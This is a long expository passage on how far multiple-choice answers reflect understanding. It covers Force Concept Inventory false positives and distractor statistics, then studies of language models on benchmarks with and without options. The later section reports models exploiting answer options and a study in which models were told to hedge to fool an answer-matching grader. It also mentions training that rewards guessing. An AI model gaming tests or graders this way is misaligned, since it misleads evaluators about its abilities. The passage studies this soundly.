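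Yasuda and Taniguchi had used subquestions in earlier surveys. Yasuda and Taniguchi (2017), in *Validating the Force Concept Inventory with Sub-Questions*, reported how often students who missed at least one subquestion still got the original question right. They separated students who said they had studied the topic from those who said they had not. The table sets their 2013 results, from 524 students, beside those of the later study:

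| Question | Later study: false positives among students scoring 15 out of 30 | 2013: correct without understanding, topic not studied | 2013: correct without understanding, topic studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11% | 11% | 8% |
| 6 | 57% | 58% | 65% |
| 7 | 62% | 35% | 61% |
| 16 | 55% | 13% | 52% |

On question 16, students who had studied the third law were four times as likely as those who had not to answer correctly without understanding. A likely reason is that students must know that forces balance at constant speed before they can misapply that rule to the car and the truck. But the two groups were different students, so other differences between them may have contributed.

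Yasuda and Taniguchi called a question invalid if studying the topic raised the share of students who answered correctly without understanding. Questions 7 and 16 clearly failed this test, and question 6 narrowly failed it. In a fuller analysis of the same survey, *Quantitative Validation of Japanese Translation of Force Concept Inventory using Sub-Questions*, Taniguchi and Yasuda no longer classed question 6 as invalid. This should not reassure teachers much, because well over half of the students who lacked the understanding got question 6 right, whether or not they had studied the topic.

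The method can undercount false positives, because students may answer the subquestions correctly by luck or for other wrong reasons. It can also overcount them when a student who understands slips on one subquestion. Yasuda and colleagues expected undercounting to be more common, making their estimates low, but they had checked the subquestions with only a few students. The comparison with question 5 is also imperfect, because its options are combinations of four forces and its subquestions ask about the same forces one at a time. Students who get the original question right are therefore likely to get the subquestions right too.

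Most of the FCI may be less prone to false positives than questions 6, 7 and 16. Yasuda and Taniguchi expected the other 27 questions to prove adequate. In *A methodology for generating subquestions for the Force Concept Inventory*, Hull, Yasuda and Mae (2024) returned to ten of the interviews and classified the answers to four questions about a rocket in space. Of 26 correct answers, three were false positives. One student was guessing. Another correctly chose a straight path for the rocket after its engine shuts off, but thought that a forward force was still acting on it. The researchers turned this into a subquestion asking which forces act on the rocket once the engine is off. Where the interviews gave them too little information, they based subquestions on the FCI designers' tables of Newtonian ideas and misconceptions, or on the steps described by students who reasoned correctly. They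 are extending the method to all 30 questions.

### How much a correct answer is worth

These results make it possible to estimate how likely it is that a student who answers correctly understands the idea. Let *u* be the share of students who understand it, *t* the share of those students who answer correctly, and *f* the share of the remaining students who also answer correctly. Of the whole class, *ut* are right with understanding and (1 − *u*)*f* are right without it. Bayes' rule divides the first group by everyone who was right:

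P(understands | correct) = *ut* / (*ut* + (1 − *u*)*f*)

Suppose half the class understands the concept being tested, and 95% of that half answer correctly, as do 30% of the other half. Then 0.5 × 0.95 = 47.5% of the class answer correctly with understanding, and 0.5 × 0.30 = 15% answer correctly without it. In total, 62.5% of the class answer correctly, and 15/62.5 = 24% of those students, or about one in four, do not understand the concept.

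In the next table, only *f* changes, and half the class understands in every row. The figures for questions 5, 7 and 16 are for students who had studied the topic.

| Correct among students who do not understand (*f*) | Whole class correct | Correct answers that reflect understanding |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (question 5) | 51.5% | 92% |
| 20% (blind guessing) | 57.5% | 83% |
| 30% | 62.5% | 76% |
| 52% (question 16) | 73.5% | 65% |
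| 61% (question 7) | 78% | 61% |

The class appears to do better on questions that let more students reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. A teacher who saw 78% on the string question and 51.5% on question 5 would probably spend the next lesson on question 5, although the same number of students understood each question.

A correct answer is also weaker evidence of understanding in classes where fewer students understand, which are the classes that most need a diagnosis. With *f* at 30%, a correct answer reflects understanding 93% of the time if 80% of students understand, but only 44% of the time if 20% do. This fits the advice of Hestenes and colleagues to treat all but high scores as an upper bound.

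Researchers use "false positive rate" for several different quantities, only one of which can be used as *f*. In the half of the Massachusetts survey that began with the FCI question, 193 students got that question right and the combined question wrong. They were 53% of the students who got the FCI question right, 37% of all 527 students, and 57% of the 337 who did not get the combined question right. The last of these percentages is *f*. The 55% for question 16 in the later Japanese study cannot be used as *f*, because it is a share of all students with a certain score.

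### Asking for the reason as well

A two-tier item asks for an answer and then for a reason, which the student picks from a second list. Only students who get both right receive full credit. The University of York (2003) published a two-tier version of the question about the falling balls. The first part has much the same five options as the FCI. The second offers three explanations, which in paraphrase are:

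- Gravity pulls twice as hard on the heavy ball, so it has twice the effect.
- Gravity pulls equally on both balls, so it has less effect on the heavy one.
- Gravity pulls twice as hard on the heavy ball, but that ball has twice the mass, so both accelerate equally.

With the second part added, someone guessing at random has only a one in fifteen chance of getting both parts right, compared with a one in five chance of getting the first part right. The second part also identifies students who remember that the balls land together but choose one of the first two explanations.

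The two-tier item may not catch the most common false positive in Massachusetts. None of its explanations matches the view of the 160 students who believed in equal forces and equal times. Only the third has the balls falling together, so a student who is sure of that can choose it by elimination and receive full credit. The combined question that Dufresne and colleagues wrote caught these students because it listed their exact mistake. The reasons in a two-tier item are also options, and like any set of distractors they may not include what students think. A free written explanation avoids this problem, as it did with the student who was right about the steel block but wrong about momentum, but someone has to mark it.

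Giving credit only when a student answers both parts correctly may also be too strict. Hull and colleagues suggest testing whether partial credit gives a better estimate of what a student knows, because a student who gets the main question right and a follow-up wrong may have made a careless mistake on the follow-up.

### Whether the errors cancel out

Hestenes and Halloun relied on the total score to even out errors on single questions. This works only partly for the two questions about the truck. A student who confuses the forces on the two vehicles gets question 16 right and the other wrong, and so still earns one of the two marks for a law the student does not understand.

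A longer test averages out errors that are as likely to raise a score as to lower it, but it doesn't remove the bias that results when false positives outnumber false negatives. Suppose a student understands the ideas behind half of the FCI's 30 questions and, as before, has a 95% chance of answering those correctly and a 30% chance on the rest. If luck on one question doesn't affect the next, the student's score will typically vary by about 2 points either way between sittings, or 6.5% of the test. A test four times as long would halve that percentage. But the student's average score is 18.75 out of 30, not 15, and the extra 12.5 percentage points remain however long the test is. They would disappear only if the false-positive rate *f* fell to 5%, the same as the false-negative rate, and blind guessing alone produces a rate of 20%.

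Yasuda and colleagues measured part of this inflation. Among students who scored 15, false positives on questions 5, 6, 7 and 16 contributed about 1.85 points on average, or 12% of the score. The share was about 16% for a score of 10 and 2% for a perfect score. They did not subtract false negatives, which would reduce the inflation somewhat, but they also left out the other 26 questions. Hull, Yasuda and colleagues (2017), in *Towards quantification of the FCI's validity*, tried to include those questions by assuming that they behave like question 5, and estimated that the true score of Japanese students can be less than half of their FCI score. This estimate is much less reliable than the 12% because it extrapolates from one question to 26 others.

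The inflation in FCI scores varies with the score, so it may not cancel out when teachers subtract a class's score before a course from its score afterward, as they often do. Other researchers had shown that guessing doesn't affect a standard measure of improvement if true scores rise in a straight line with FCI scores, but Yasuda and colleagues saw no reason in their data to assume a straight line. Teaching can also make false positives more common. If the 2013 figures for question 16 held for a single class before and after a course, its score on that question could rise from 13% to 52% without any student coming to understand Newton's third law.

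## What statistics can recover from students' wrong choices

A student who scores 15 out of 30 on the FCI has usually chosen 15 of its 120 distractors, but the score doesn't show which ones. Distractor analysis is useful because students' wrong choices follow patterns. One wrong answer is ambiguous, but a student with a mistaken belief should choose distractors that fit it on several questions, and other students with the same belief should choose the same ones. Researchers have found many such patterns in thousands of answer sheets.

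### Which students choose which distractor

An item response curve plots the percentage of students who chose a particular option against their total score. *An item response curves analysis of the Force Concept Inventory* (Morris, Harshman and colleagues, 2012) presents these curves for every option on the FCI, using more than 4,500 answer sheets from Harvard, Mississippi State and Rice universities. The method needs only counting. For example, of the 116 students with a total score of 20 who answered question 8, 81 chose the correct option, so that option's curve passes through 70% at a score of 20. Repeating this for every score and option gives five curves per question.

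The question about the ball thrown straight up shows what the curves can add. Only 26% of students answered it correctly, and the most popular option depended on the total score:

| Total score | Most popular option |
|---|---|
| Below 5 | B: a shrinking upward force, then gravity that grows as the ball falls |
| 8 to 16 | C: constant gravity, plus an upward force that shrinks until the top |
| Above 17 | D: constant gravity and nothing else (correct) |

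A right-or-wrong mark treats B and C alike, but students who chose C tended to know more mechanics than those who chose B. The physics supports this ranking, since C has gravity right and adds one force too many. Morris and colleagues suggest that test scorers could in effect give partial credit for the better wrong answers. This doesn't work for every question. In one about a head-on collision between a truck and a car, three of the five options each attracted fewer than 2% of students, so knowing which option a student chose adds little to knowing whether the answer was right.

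The curves for correct options have to start low, because a student with a total score of 3 has by definition answered only 10% of the questions correctly. Morris and colleagues credited well-chosen distractors when they found that no correct option drew more than 12% of students at the very bottom of the scale, where blind guessing would give 20%. The total score does not fix how wrong answers divide among the distractors, and that division is more informative than the low start.

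The curves can also reveal learning that a total score hides. Walter and Smith (2021), in *Comparing pre/post item response curves to identify changes in misconceptions*, compared the curves of 9,354 students before and after a physics course. On the collision question, low-scoring students were less likely after the course to say that the heavier truck exerts the larger force. There was a similar but weaker shift among 2,414 students whose total scores had changed by no more than two points. Those students must have lost about as many marks on other questions as they gained on this one, and the curves do not show whether they forgot something or were unlucky. On the question about the bowling ball falling from an airliner, students with a given total were less likely to be right after the course than before. Their scores had risen because of other questions, so a teacher can see that this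 topic needs more time.

### How strongly a class's answers cluster

A simpler statistic needs only the number of students who chose each option on one question. Bao and Redish (2001), in *Concentration analysis*, proposed a concentration factor, *C*, that is 0 when answers spread evenly over all the options and 1 when everyone chooses the same one. For *N* students and *m* options, with *n*₁ students choosing the first option, *n*₂ the second, and so on:

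C = [√m / (√m − 1)] × [√(n₁² + n₂² + … + nₘ²) / N − 1/√m]

Squaring the counts gives large clusters extra weight. A perfectly even spread would produce 1/√*m*, so subtracting that value makes the minimum 0. The first bracket rescales the result so that the maximum is 1.

Suppose 100 students answer two five-option questions, and 30 get each one right:

| | Correct | Distractor 1 | Distractor 2 | Distractor 3 | Distractor 4 |
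|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First question | 30 | 60 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Second question | 30 | 20 | 20 | 15 | 15 |

For the first question, the squares add up to 4,534. The square root is 67.3, or 0.673 after dividing by 100. Subtracting 1/√5, or 0.447, leaves 0.226, and multiplying by 1.809 gives *C* = 0.41. For the second question, the squares add up to 2,150, and the same steps give *C* = 0.03. The two questions have the same score, but only the first has one common wrong answer that a teacher could plan a lesson around.

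Bao and Redish found real pairs like this among 778 students at the University of Maryland, mostly engineering majors, who took the original 29-question FCI before their course. On the collision question, 33% answered correctly, and *C* was 0.50 because 66% chose the answer that the truck exerts the greater force. On a question about the path of a rocket while its engine fires, 34% answered correctly, but *C* was only 0.08.

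A low value is hard to interpret because students may be guessing, may hold several beliefs that the distractors capture equally well, or may share a belief that none of the distractors expresses. For example, many of Rebello and Zollman's students drew a diagonal path for the falling bowling ball, which none of the distractors showed.

*C* includes the correct answers, so it rises when nearly everyone is right. Bao and Redish defined a second measure, Γ (gamma), which applies the same calculation to the wrong answers alone. In the invented example, Γ is 0.72 for the first question and 0.01 for the second.

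A question about the forces on a hockey puck sliding over ice after a kick shows why wrong answers deserve separate study. Two popular distractors include a forward force that does not exist, but only one of them also includes the real upward push of the ice. In traditionally taught classes, the share of students choosing the distractor without the upward push fell from 27% to 8% over the course. The share choosing the one with it fell only from 42% to 38%, and Γ rose from 0.29 to 0.55. Bao and Redish concluded that students had become much better at recognising the push of the ice, while many still believed that motion needs a force. These are class totals, so they do not show which students changed their answers. But Morris and colleagues found a matching order across score levels, with the distractor without the upward push most popular among low scorers and the one with it most popular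 among middle scorers.

### Distractors that students choose together

Both of these methods look at one question at a time. A network analysis can test whether the same students choose related distractors on different questions. Wells, Henderson and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the structure of misconceptions in the Force Concept Inventory*, call their version modified module analysis. It works as follows:

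1. Treat each distractor as a point in a network, leaving out any that fewer than 30 students chose.
2. Calculate the correlation between choosing one distractor and choosing another, for every pair.
3. Link two distractors if their correlation is above 0.2 and statistically significant.
4. Run an algorithm that divides the network into groups with many links inside them and few between them.
5. Repeat the grouping on 1,000 random resamples of the students, and keep two distractors together only if they land in the same group more than 80% of the time.

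The correlation in the second step corrects for popularity. If half the students choose one distractor and 40% choose another, about 20% will choose both even if the two choices are unrelated. If 30% choose both, the correlation is (0.30 − 0.20) / √(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.41, and the method links the two distractors. An earlier form of module analysis, by Brewe, Bruun and Bearden, counted joint choices without this correction and found nine groups of distractors in the answers of 143 Danish physics students. When Wells and colleagues tried the earlier form on their much larger data set, they found only one or two groups.

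Their data came from an introductory mechanics course at one large American university, with 4,509 students tested before instruction and 4,716 after it. They analysed men and women separately and counted every group that appeared for either. That gave 9 groups before the course and 11 after it. Four sets of distractors found after the course are listed here, with the average share of students who still chose them:

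| Apparent belief | Situations in the questions | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady motion needs a larger force forwards | A lift rising; a box pushed across a floor | 42% | 37% |
| The heavier or more active object pushes harder | A truck hitting a car; a car pushing a truck; one student pushing another | 32% | 33% |
| Anything moving has a force in its direction of motion | A ball in a channel; a boy on a rope swing; a puck; a thrown ball; a tennis ball | 22% | 20% |
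| An object released from a circular path keeps curving | A ball leaving a channel; a ball whose string breaks | 14% | 5% |

This is good evidence that wrong answers carry information. The algorithm received only the answer letters, not the content of the questions, yet it grouped distractors that a physicist would recognise as related. These figures would give a teacher reason to return to steady motion and Newton's third law.

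The counts of 9 and 11 are less reliable than the groups themselves. The five distractors about a force in the direction of motion formed one group among women and two smaller groups among men, so they account for three of the 11. Three groups before the course and four after it came from questions that share a stem. In one such pair, a student chooses the wrong path for a kicked puck and then, on the next question, chooses the speed that would be correct if that path were right. The second answer depends on the first, so the test records one mistake twice. Wells and colleagues recommend that future physics tests avoid linking questions like this. One of the linked pairs, about a rocket after its engine shuts off, may still reflect a misconception, because both answers fit the idea of a push that fades.

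A group can also contain more than one idea. The second group includes the wrong answer that the heavier vehicle exerts more force when the truck hits the car, and the wrong answer that the lighter one does when the car pushes the truck. A student who applied a rule about weight alone would not choose both. The students may be combining two rules, or they may not know the third law and judge each case by whatever stands out. Wells and colleagues state that their method cannot distinguish a stable misconception from separate pieces of reasoning that a situation triggers.

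If students often choose option B for the thrown ball because they believe gravity gets much stronger near the ground, those students should also give this as the reason a falling stone speeds up. Wells and colleagues found these two distractors together, but in only one of their four sets of results, and only after lowering the required agreement between resamples from the 80% used in their main test to 60%. The stone question can therefore narrow down why a student chose B, but the evidence for this is weak.

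*Are All Wrong FCI Answers Equivalent?* (Dedic, Rosenfield and Lasry, 2010) grouped students instead of distractors. It applied latent Markov analysis to all the choices, right and wrong, on four FCI questions. This method assumes that each student belongs to one of several hidden groups, and that each group has its own probability of choosing each option. It uses the students' answers to estimate these probabilities and the chance that a student changes groups after instruction. Four questions with five options each allow 625 answer patterns, which the paper reduced to seven groups.

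The movements between the groups suggested that the groups formed a ladder. Students near the top gave Newtonian answers more consistently, but they also chose certain wrong answers more often than students lower down. This fits the curves for the thrown ball, where C becomes more popular before the correct answer replaces it. Dedic and colleagues inferred that students with similar answers shared similar reasoning. The model does not test that inference, since it would produce the same seven groups even if students within a group had reasoned differently.

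### Measuring randomness in wrong answers

These studies mostly used hundreds or thousands of students and a test whose distractors had a long history of research. A teacher with one class and a homemade quiz has neither. Diener, Frick and Kriek (2026), in *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors*, published a measure that they intend for this situation. It uses entropy, the average amount of information in bits, and applies it only to the wrong answers. If *p*₁ is the share of wrong answers that went to the first distractor, *p*₂ the share that went to the second, and so on, then:

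H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

D′ = 2^H

*D*′ is the number of equally popular distractors that would produce the same spread of wrong answers. Dividing it by the number of distractors available gives a scaled value, which is 1 when wrong answers are spread evenly across them. In the invented example, each question has four distractors. *D*′ is 1.8 for the first question and nearly 4 for the second, so the scaled values are 0.44 and 0.99.

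Diener and colleagues tried the measure on the Force and Motion Conceptual Evaluation, a 47-question test that covers much the same physics as the FCI and has five to nine options per question. Students in an introductory course at a university in Botswana took it voluntarily, 48 in 2021 and 206 in 2022. Median scores were low, at 19% in 2021 and 15% in 2022. Ranking the questions by randomness gave similar orders for the two cohorts, with a rank correlation of 0.78, where 1 would mean identical orders.

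They then looked at seven questions that few students answered correctly and whose wrong answers were highly concentrated. Earlier research had linked particular distractors on these questions to known misconceptions, and about 80% of the wrong answers in each cohort fell on those distractors. One passage in the paper gives 89% and 88%, but the question-level figures support the lower number. Across all 36 questions with a documented misconception, the match was 68% in one cohort and 65% in the other.

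A further check compared the stronger and weaker halves of each cohort. Among students who got a given question wrong, those in the stronger half were more likely to choose the documented distractor in 13 of 14 comparisons across the seven questions. Diener and colleagues argue that this points to a real misconception, because a distractor that merely looked plausible should not appeal more to students who know more. This is reasonable evidence, but nobody asked the students to explain their choices.

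The measure can go wrong when one misconception fits several distractors. Suppose 60 students share a belief, and a question has four distractors. If only one distractor expresses the belief, all 60 choose it and the scaled value is 0.25. If three express it equally well, the students may divide evenly among them, and the value rises to 0.75 even though they still share the same belief.

Something similar happened on three sets of questions about objects that reverse direction. In the smaller cohort, two neighbouring questions had values of 0.28 and 0.68, yet 83% and 80% of the wrong answers on them matched the same misconception. Diener and colleagues attribute nearly all of the gap to the number of distractors that expressed that misconception. Two other clusters of questions did not show this pattern. In one of them, a question had a high value because its documented misconception accounted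 for only 14% of the wrong answers in one cohort and 2% in the other. Most students who got it wrong were making one or more other mistakes.

Like a low concentration factor, a high value is therefore ambiguous, and Diener and colleagues say so in their discussion. In their abstract, however, they write that the questions other researchers had flagged as unreliable are exactly those with the most random wrong answers. The results don't show an exact match, since one flagged question had values of 0.50 and 0.53, while an unflagged question about reversing direction had 0.71 and 0.80.

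Diener and colleagues also call the method independent of sample size, which is too strong. In a small class, some distractors go unchosen by chance, so wrong answers tend to look more concentrated than in a large one. All seven concentrated questions had lower values in the cohort of 48 than in the cohort of 206, which is consistent with this bias. They plan to add a correction for small classes. Until then, a teacher can use a low value as a reason to look more closely at a question, which is the main use they propose.

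### When the setting changes the answer

All these methods work best if students carry the same belief from one question to the next. *Messung von Konzeptualisierungsfähigkeit in der Mechanik* (Schecker and Gerdes, 1999) tested whether they do by giving German school students original FCI questions and reworded versions with the same physics.

Of the 42 students who included a forward force among those acting on a golf ball in flight, 23 left it out when the ball was a football. Schecker and Gerdes thought this change was too large to be random and suspected that the students' different experiences of the two sports played a part.

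The effect varied by distractor. Another 31 students had chosen a different distractor for the golf ball, one that Bao and Redish also link to the belief that motion needs a force, and 26 of them chose the corresponding option for the football. Some wrong answers are thus fairly stable across settings and others are not, and one answer is not enough to tell which kind it is. When Schecker and Gerdes replaced the thrown steel ball with a bullet fired straight up, many students switched from option C to D or from D to C.

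This instability makes patterns in a class a poor guide to individual students. Schecker and Gerdes sorted the answers of 49 students to seven FCI questions into three types. Newtonian answers were correct, impetus answers assumed a push stored in the moving object, and Aristotelian answers treated rest as the natural state or ignored gravity. Each type made up roughly a third of all the answers, but no student gave mainly Aristotelian answers. Only two of the seven questions offered all three types, so the exact proportions mean little.

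Schecker and Gerdes cite a starker result from the test that preceded the FCI. Before instruction, 66% of university students chose at least one option implying that a constant force produces a constant speed, but only 2% chose such options consistently.

### Different reasoning behind identical answers

Whether statistics can separate two lines of reasoning depends on the test's questions. Students who say that the car pushes harder on the truck while both are speeding up may believe that the active vehicle always exerts more force, or they may be misapplying Newton's second law, as Sands and colleagues found. Statistical analysis of that question alone cannot separate the two.

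The FCI's next question, in which the car and truck move at constant speed, can separate them, because only students who believe that the active vehicle pushes harder should choose the car again. In Wells and colleagues' main results, the wrong answer that the car pushes harder belonged to the third-law group when the vehicles were speeding up but not when their speed was constant. We would expect this difference if many students were misapplying the second law, but the grouping alone cannot confirm that they were.

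If two lines of reasoning lead to the same option on every question, the students who use them give identical answers. The response curves, concentration factors and groups will then be the same whichever reasoning the students used, however many students take the test. A new question could distinguish the two lines of reasoning, but its author would first have to suspect that the second existed. Yasuda and colleagues could write their subquestions about the truck only because interviews had already revealed the incorrect reasoning.

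## Benchmark questions put to language models with and without options

Rebello and Zollman gave each student a question in only one format, because a student who has seen the options can't forget them. A language model keeps nothing from one session to the next unless someone supplies it again. Researchers can therefore ask the same model a question with and without options, in separate sessions, and see which answers change as well as whether the average score changes.

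In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) tested 27 models on questions from 15 benchmarks, with and without answer options. Eleven were reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. These included OpenAI's o3, Alibaba's Qwen3 and smaller versions of DeepSeek's R1. The other 16 included GPT-4o and several sizes of Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Newer models have since replaced all 27, so the figures describe an earlier generation.

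Some of the benchmarks, such as MMLU, began as multiple-choice tests. Raman and colleagues dropped questions that make no sense without options, such as those containing "which of the following", and removed the options from the rest. Dropping these questions cut MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, from 12,032 questions to 7,130. Other benchmarks, including two sets of maths problems, began without options. For most of these benchmarks, the researchers used existing multiple-choice versions with distractors taken from 60 language models' wrong answers. Rebello and Zollman had built distractors from their students' answers in much the same way.

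The main formats differ in when the model sees the options:

| Format | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Options never | The question alone |
| Options first | The question and options together, before any reasoning |
| Options later | The question alone, then the options once the model has finished reasoning |
| Options only | The options without the question |

In a further variation, "none of the above" took the place of one option.

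### How much the options add

Options raise a score even if the model only guesses. Let *k* be the number of options, *A*_FT the share of questions a model answers correctly in free text, and *A*_MC the share it answers correctly when it sees the options first. If the model answers the same questions correctly in both formats and guesses blindly on the rest, its multiple-choice score should be *A*_FT + (1 − *A*_FT)/*k*. Raman and colleagues use the term exploitation, *E*, for anything above that:

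E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT × (k − 1)/k

A model that scores 90% with four options and 60% without them gets 30 more questions right per 100 when it has options. Guessing explains 10 of those, a quarter of the 40 it could not answer without options. The other 20 need another explanation, and *E* expresses them as a proportion of all questions: (0.90 − 0.25) − 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.20. With ten options and the same two scores, guessing would explain only 4 of the 30, and *E* would be 0.26.

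Raman and colleagues report that all models above roughly 50 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, a rough measure of its size) scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when given the options first. They found even larger gaps for reasoning models. In nearly all of the models, guessing could not account for the gap.

These general figures cannot apply to o3, which answered 77% of the questions correctly without options. Even with a perfect multiple-choice score, its gap could be at most 23 points and its *E* at most 0.17 on four-option questions. For a model that answers 95% correctly without options, *E* cannot exceed about 0.04. A low *E* may therefore mean only that the questions were too easy to reveal anything, which matters for any newer model tested on the same benchmarks. This limit also helps explain why the highest values came mostly from smaller reasoning models.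 Nearly all the reasoning models scored above 90% with options, so the differences between them came largely from their scores without options.

The timing of the options made a large difference. When a model had to finish its reasoning before it saw them, its multiple-choice score remained a good guide to its free-text performance. This test works best with models that can then pick a letter without reasoning again. Most reasoning models cannot do this, but Qwen3 can because users can switch its reasoning off. Raman and colleagues compared Qwen3 and the non-reasoning models with the options shown either before or after the reasoning, and subtracted the score each model could get by seeing only the options. All but one still did better when they could reason with the options in view, and the Qwen3 models gained the most.

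### What a model does with the list

A list of options may help a model notice that its answer is wrong, a check it lacks when someone asks it an ordinary question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, noticed that models wrote longer responses when they had options. The models typically began by solving the question as if it were open-ended. If their result was not on the list, they tried again or checked the options one by one.

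A second attempt may be sound, so a high *E* does not show that a model reached its extra correct answers by bad reasoning. Picking the option nearest to a wrong result is harder to defend. Raman and colleagues looked at questions that reasoning models answered correctly with options and incorrectly without. In about 23% of those cases, the correct option was the closest to the model's wrong free-text answer. The share was far higher for some other models, reaching 86% for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. When a model picks the right option this way, the result is a false positive, because the model calculated wrongly and used the options to reach the correct answer.

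Training may partly explain why reasoning models gain so much. Developers often train them by rewarding final answers that a program can check. Guo, Ge and colleagues warn in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* that when the training questions are multiple-choice, a model can earn the reward by guessing or simple elimination. Raman and colleagues compared finished models, so their results cannot show how much of the gap came from such training.

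### When the grader is too strict

Grading errors could also explain part of the gap. Raman and colleagues marked free-text answers with a program that rounds the official answer to the number of decimal places in the model's answer and requires the two to be equal. If the official answer is 3.14 and the model writes 3.1416, the program marks it wrong. The researchers intended to penalise excess precision, but the same model would probably have received credit for choosing 3.14 from a list.

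Such cases inflate *E*. If 15 of the 40 free-text failures in the worked example were really acceptable answers, the free-text score would rise from 60% to 75%, and *E* would fall from 0.20 to 0.09. The options may also clarify an ambiguous question, and a model that benefits from this has not exploited anything.

Answer matching deals with much of this problem. The model under test receives the question without the options and writes its own answer. A second model then receives the question, that answer and the official one, and decides whether the two answers mean the same thing. For example, one MMLU-Pro question compares the wavelengths of light from lithium that has lost two electrons with those from hydrogen. "One-ninth as long" and "shorter by a factor of nine" are the same answer, but a program that compares text would treat them as different. Judging an answer is easier with the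 official one to compare it to, because the second model does not need to work out the solution itself.

Chandak and colleagues tested several ways of scoring one model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the hardest problems in a maths benchmark. They compared each method's verdicts with those of a reliable program that checks written mathematical answers. Their measure of agreement, Scott's π, corrects for chance and reads on the same scale as Cohen's kappa:

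| Scoring method | Agreement with the checked written answers |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3 1.7B, a much smaller model | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 judging without the official answer | 0.72 |
| Model judges each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

In 85% of the disagreements between ordinary multiple choice and free text, multiple choice gave the model credit for a question it got wrong in free text. Judging each option separately gave a score of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but it often credited different questions, so a correct average is not enough to show that a method grades individual questions correctly.

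Chandak and colleagues also had people grade written answers to questions from GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. They kept only questions that both graders thought were clear without options and had a single correct answer, which left 126 from GPQA Diamond and 493 from MMLU-Pro. On these questions, the best answer matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as two humans agreed with each other. Scores on the GPQA Diamond questions fell by over 20% without options, and the best model scored 60%. Strict grading and unclear questions therefore cannot fully explain why models score higher with options, but the studies differ too much to show how much these two factors contributed to the gap Raman and colleagues found.

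Removing the options also changed how the models ranked on GPQA Diamond. Llama 4 Scout and WizardLM 2 dropped, while several small commercial models rose, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. The free-text responses were shorter, which saved about as much as the second model cost.

A model might get a wrong answer past the matcher by hedging. In *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) told two models to write long answers, to include several possibilities when unsure, or to put the right answer first and contradict it later. On the lithium question, the hedged answer mentioned a factor "related to the square of the atomic number" without committing to nine. These tactics generally lowered scores, except with the smallest of the four matchers, Gemma 2 2B, which gave inflated scores on GPQA Diamond and sometimes accepted every answer in a group. The researchers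 used fixed instructions, so a model trained to get past a matcher might do better.

Answer matching works only for questions that have one correct answer or come with a complete list of correct answers. It compares only final answers, so a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning still gets full credit.

### Choosing an answer without seeing the question

Options can reveal the answer even without the question. When Raman and colleagues hid the questions, most models still beat random guessing, and the weakest reasoning model did better than the strongest non-reasoning model. Qwen3 32B had the largest margin, at 13 percentage points above chance. The results depended heavily on the benchmark. All but one of the reasoning models scored above 80% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense with two options per question. Where models did worse than chance, the benchmark had usually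 been written without options at first. Most of those benchmarks took their wrong options from real wrong answers, so such options may be harder to tell from correct answers than ones invented for a test.

Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct answer from the options alone, then tested it on questions it had not trained on. It scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 51% on MMMU-Pro, a ten-option benchmark about images, without seeing the images either. These scores show how much information about the answer the options contain, but not that other models use it when they can also read the question.

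More options with harder distractors look like an obvious remedy, and MMLU-Pro has both. To compare tests with different numbers of options, Raman and colleagues put options-only accuracy, *A*, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

(kA − 1) / (k − 1)

On this scale, most models without special training scored lower on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, but still above chance. The two Mistral models scored higher on MMLU-Pro. Reasoning models kept more of their advantage than the others.

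Chandak and colleagues' trained model did better on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, reversing the usual order. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, or 0.34 on this scale, and 39% on MMLU, or 0.19. Before training, it had scored 23% on MMLU-Pro, or 0.14. One likely reason is that GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, wrote the additional distractors, and its wording may differ from that of the original options in ways a model can learn. A distractor can therefore be easy to recognise from its wording even if it is hard to rule out by working through the question.

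### Working out the missing question

A model that does well without seeing the question may not be using a superficial shortcut. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, which their developers have since replaced. They used 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. Every model scored well above chance when given only the options. GPT-5 reached 56% on ARC, a benchmark of school science questions, where chance is about 25%.

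To see how the models chose answers without the question, the researchers read 180 chains of thought from three of them. Some used shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled relevant facts, ruled out false statements, noticed what the options had in common, or guessed the question and answered it. Given options that listed groups of cell parts, one model guessed that the question asked which parts all complex cells share. It ruled out chloroplasts and cell walls because they belong to plants, and chose the membrane, nucleus and mitochondrion. This reasoning requires some knowledge of biology, which the question was meant to test.

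When a model guessed the question before answering on ARC, its guess matched the real question in meaning 83% of the time when the answer was right and 9% when the answer was wrong. On MMLU, the figures were 77% and 13%. Balepur and colleagues take this as evidence that inferring the question can lead to a correct answer. But part of the gap would be expected anyway, because a model that invents a question to suit a wrong option will almost never arrive at the real question, which has a different answer. The researchers also could not rule out that the models had seen some of the questions in training, although no guess matched the original word for word.

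The evidence also depends on how accurately the chains of thought describe what the models did. In one of three checks, Balepur and colleagues altered the options of 42 questions, for instance by adding a duplicate of the correct answer. Every time, the model's output either mentioned the change or gave a different answer. The researchers treated the chains of thought as "soft evidence", which seems reasonable, since a chain of thought that mentions a conspicuous duplicate may still omit a subtler influence.

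Balepur and colleagues mostly compared the same model with and without reasoning, and found that reasoning improved the options-only score in 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark. Raman and colleagues' results might suggest a higher number, but they came from comparing different models, and reasoning models may be stronger in other ways as well.

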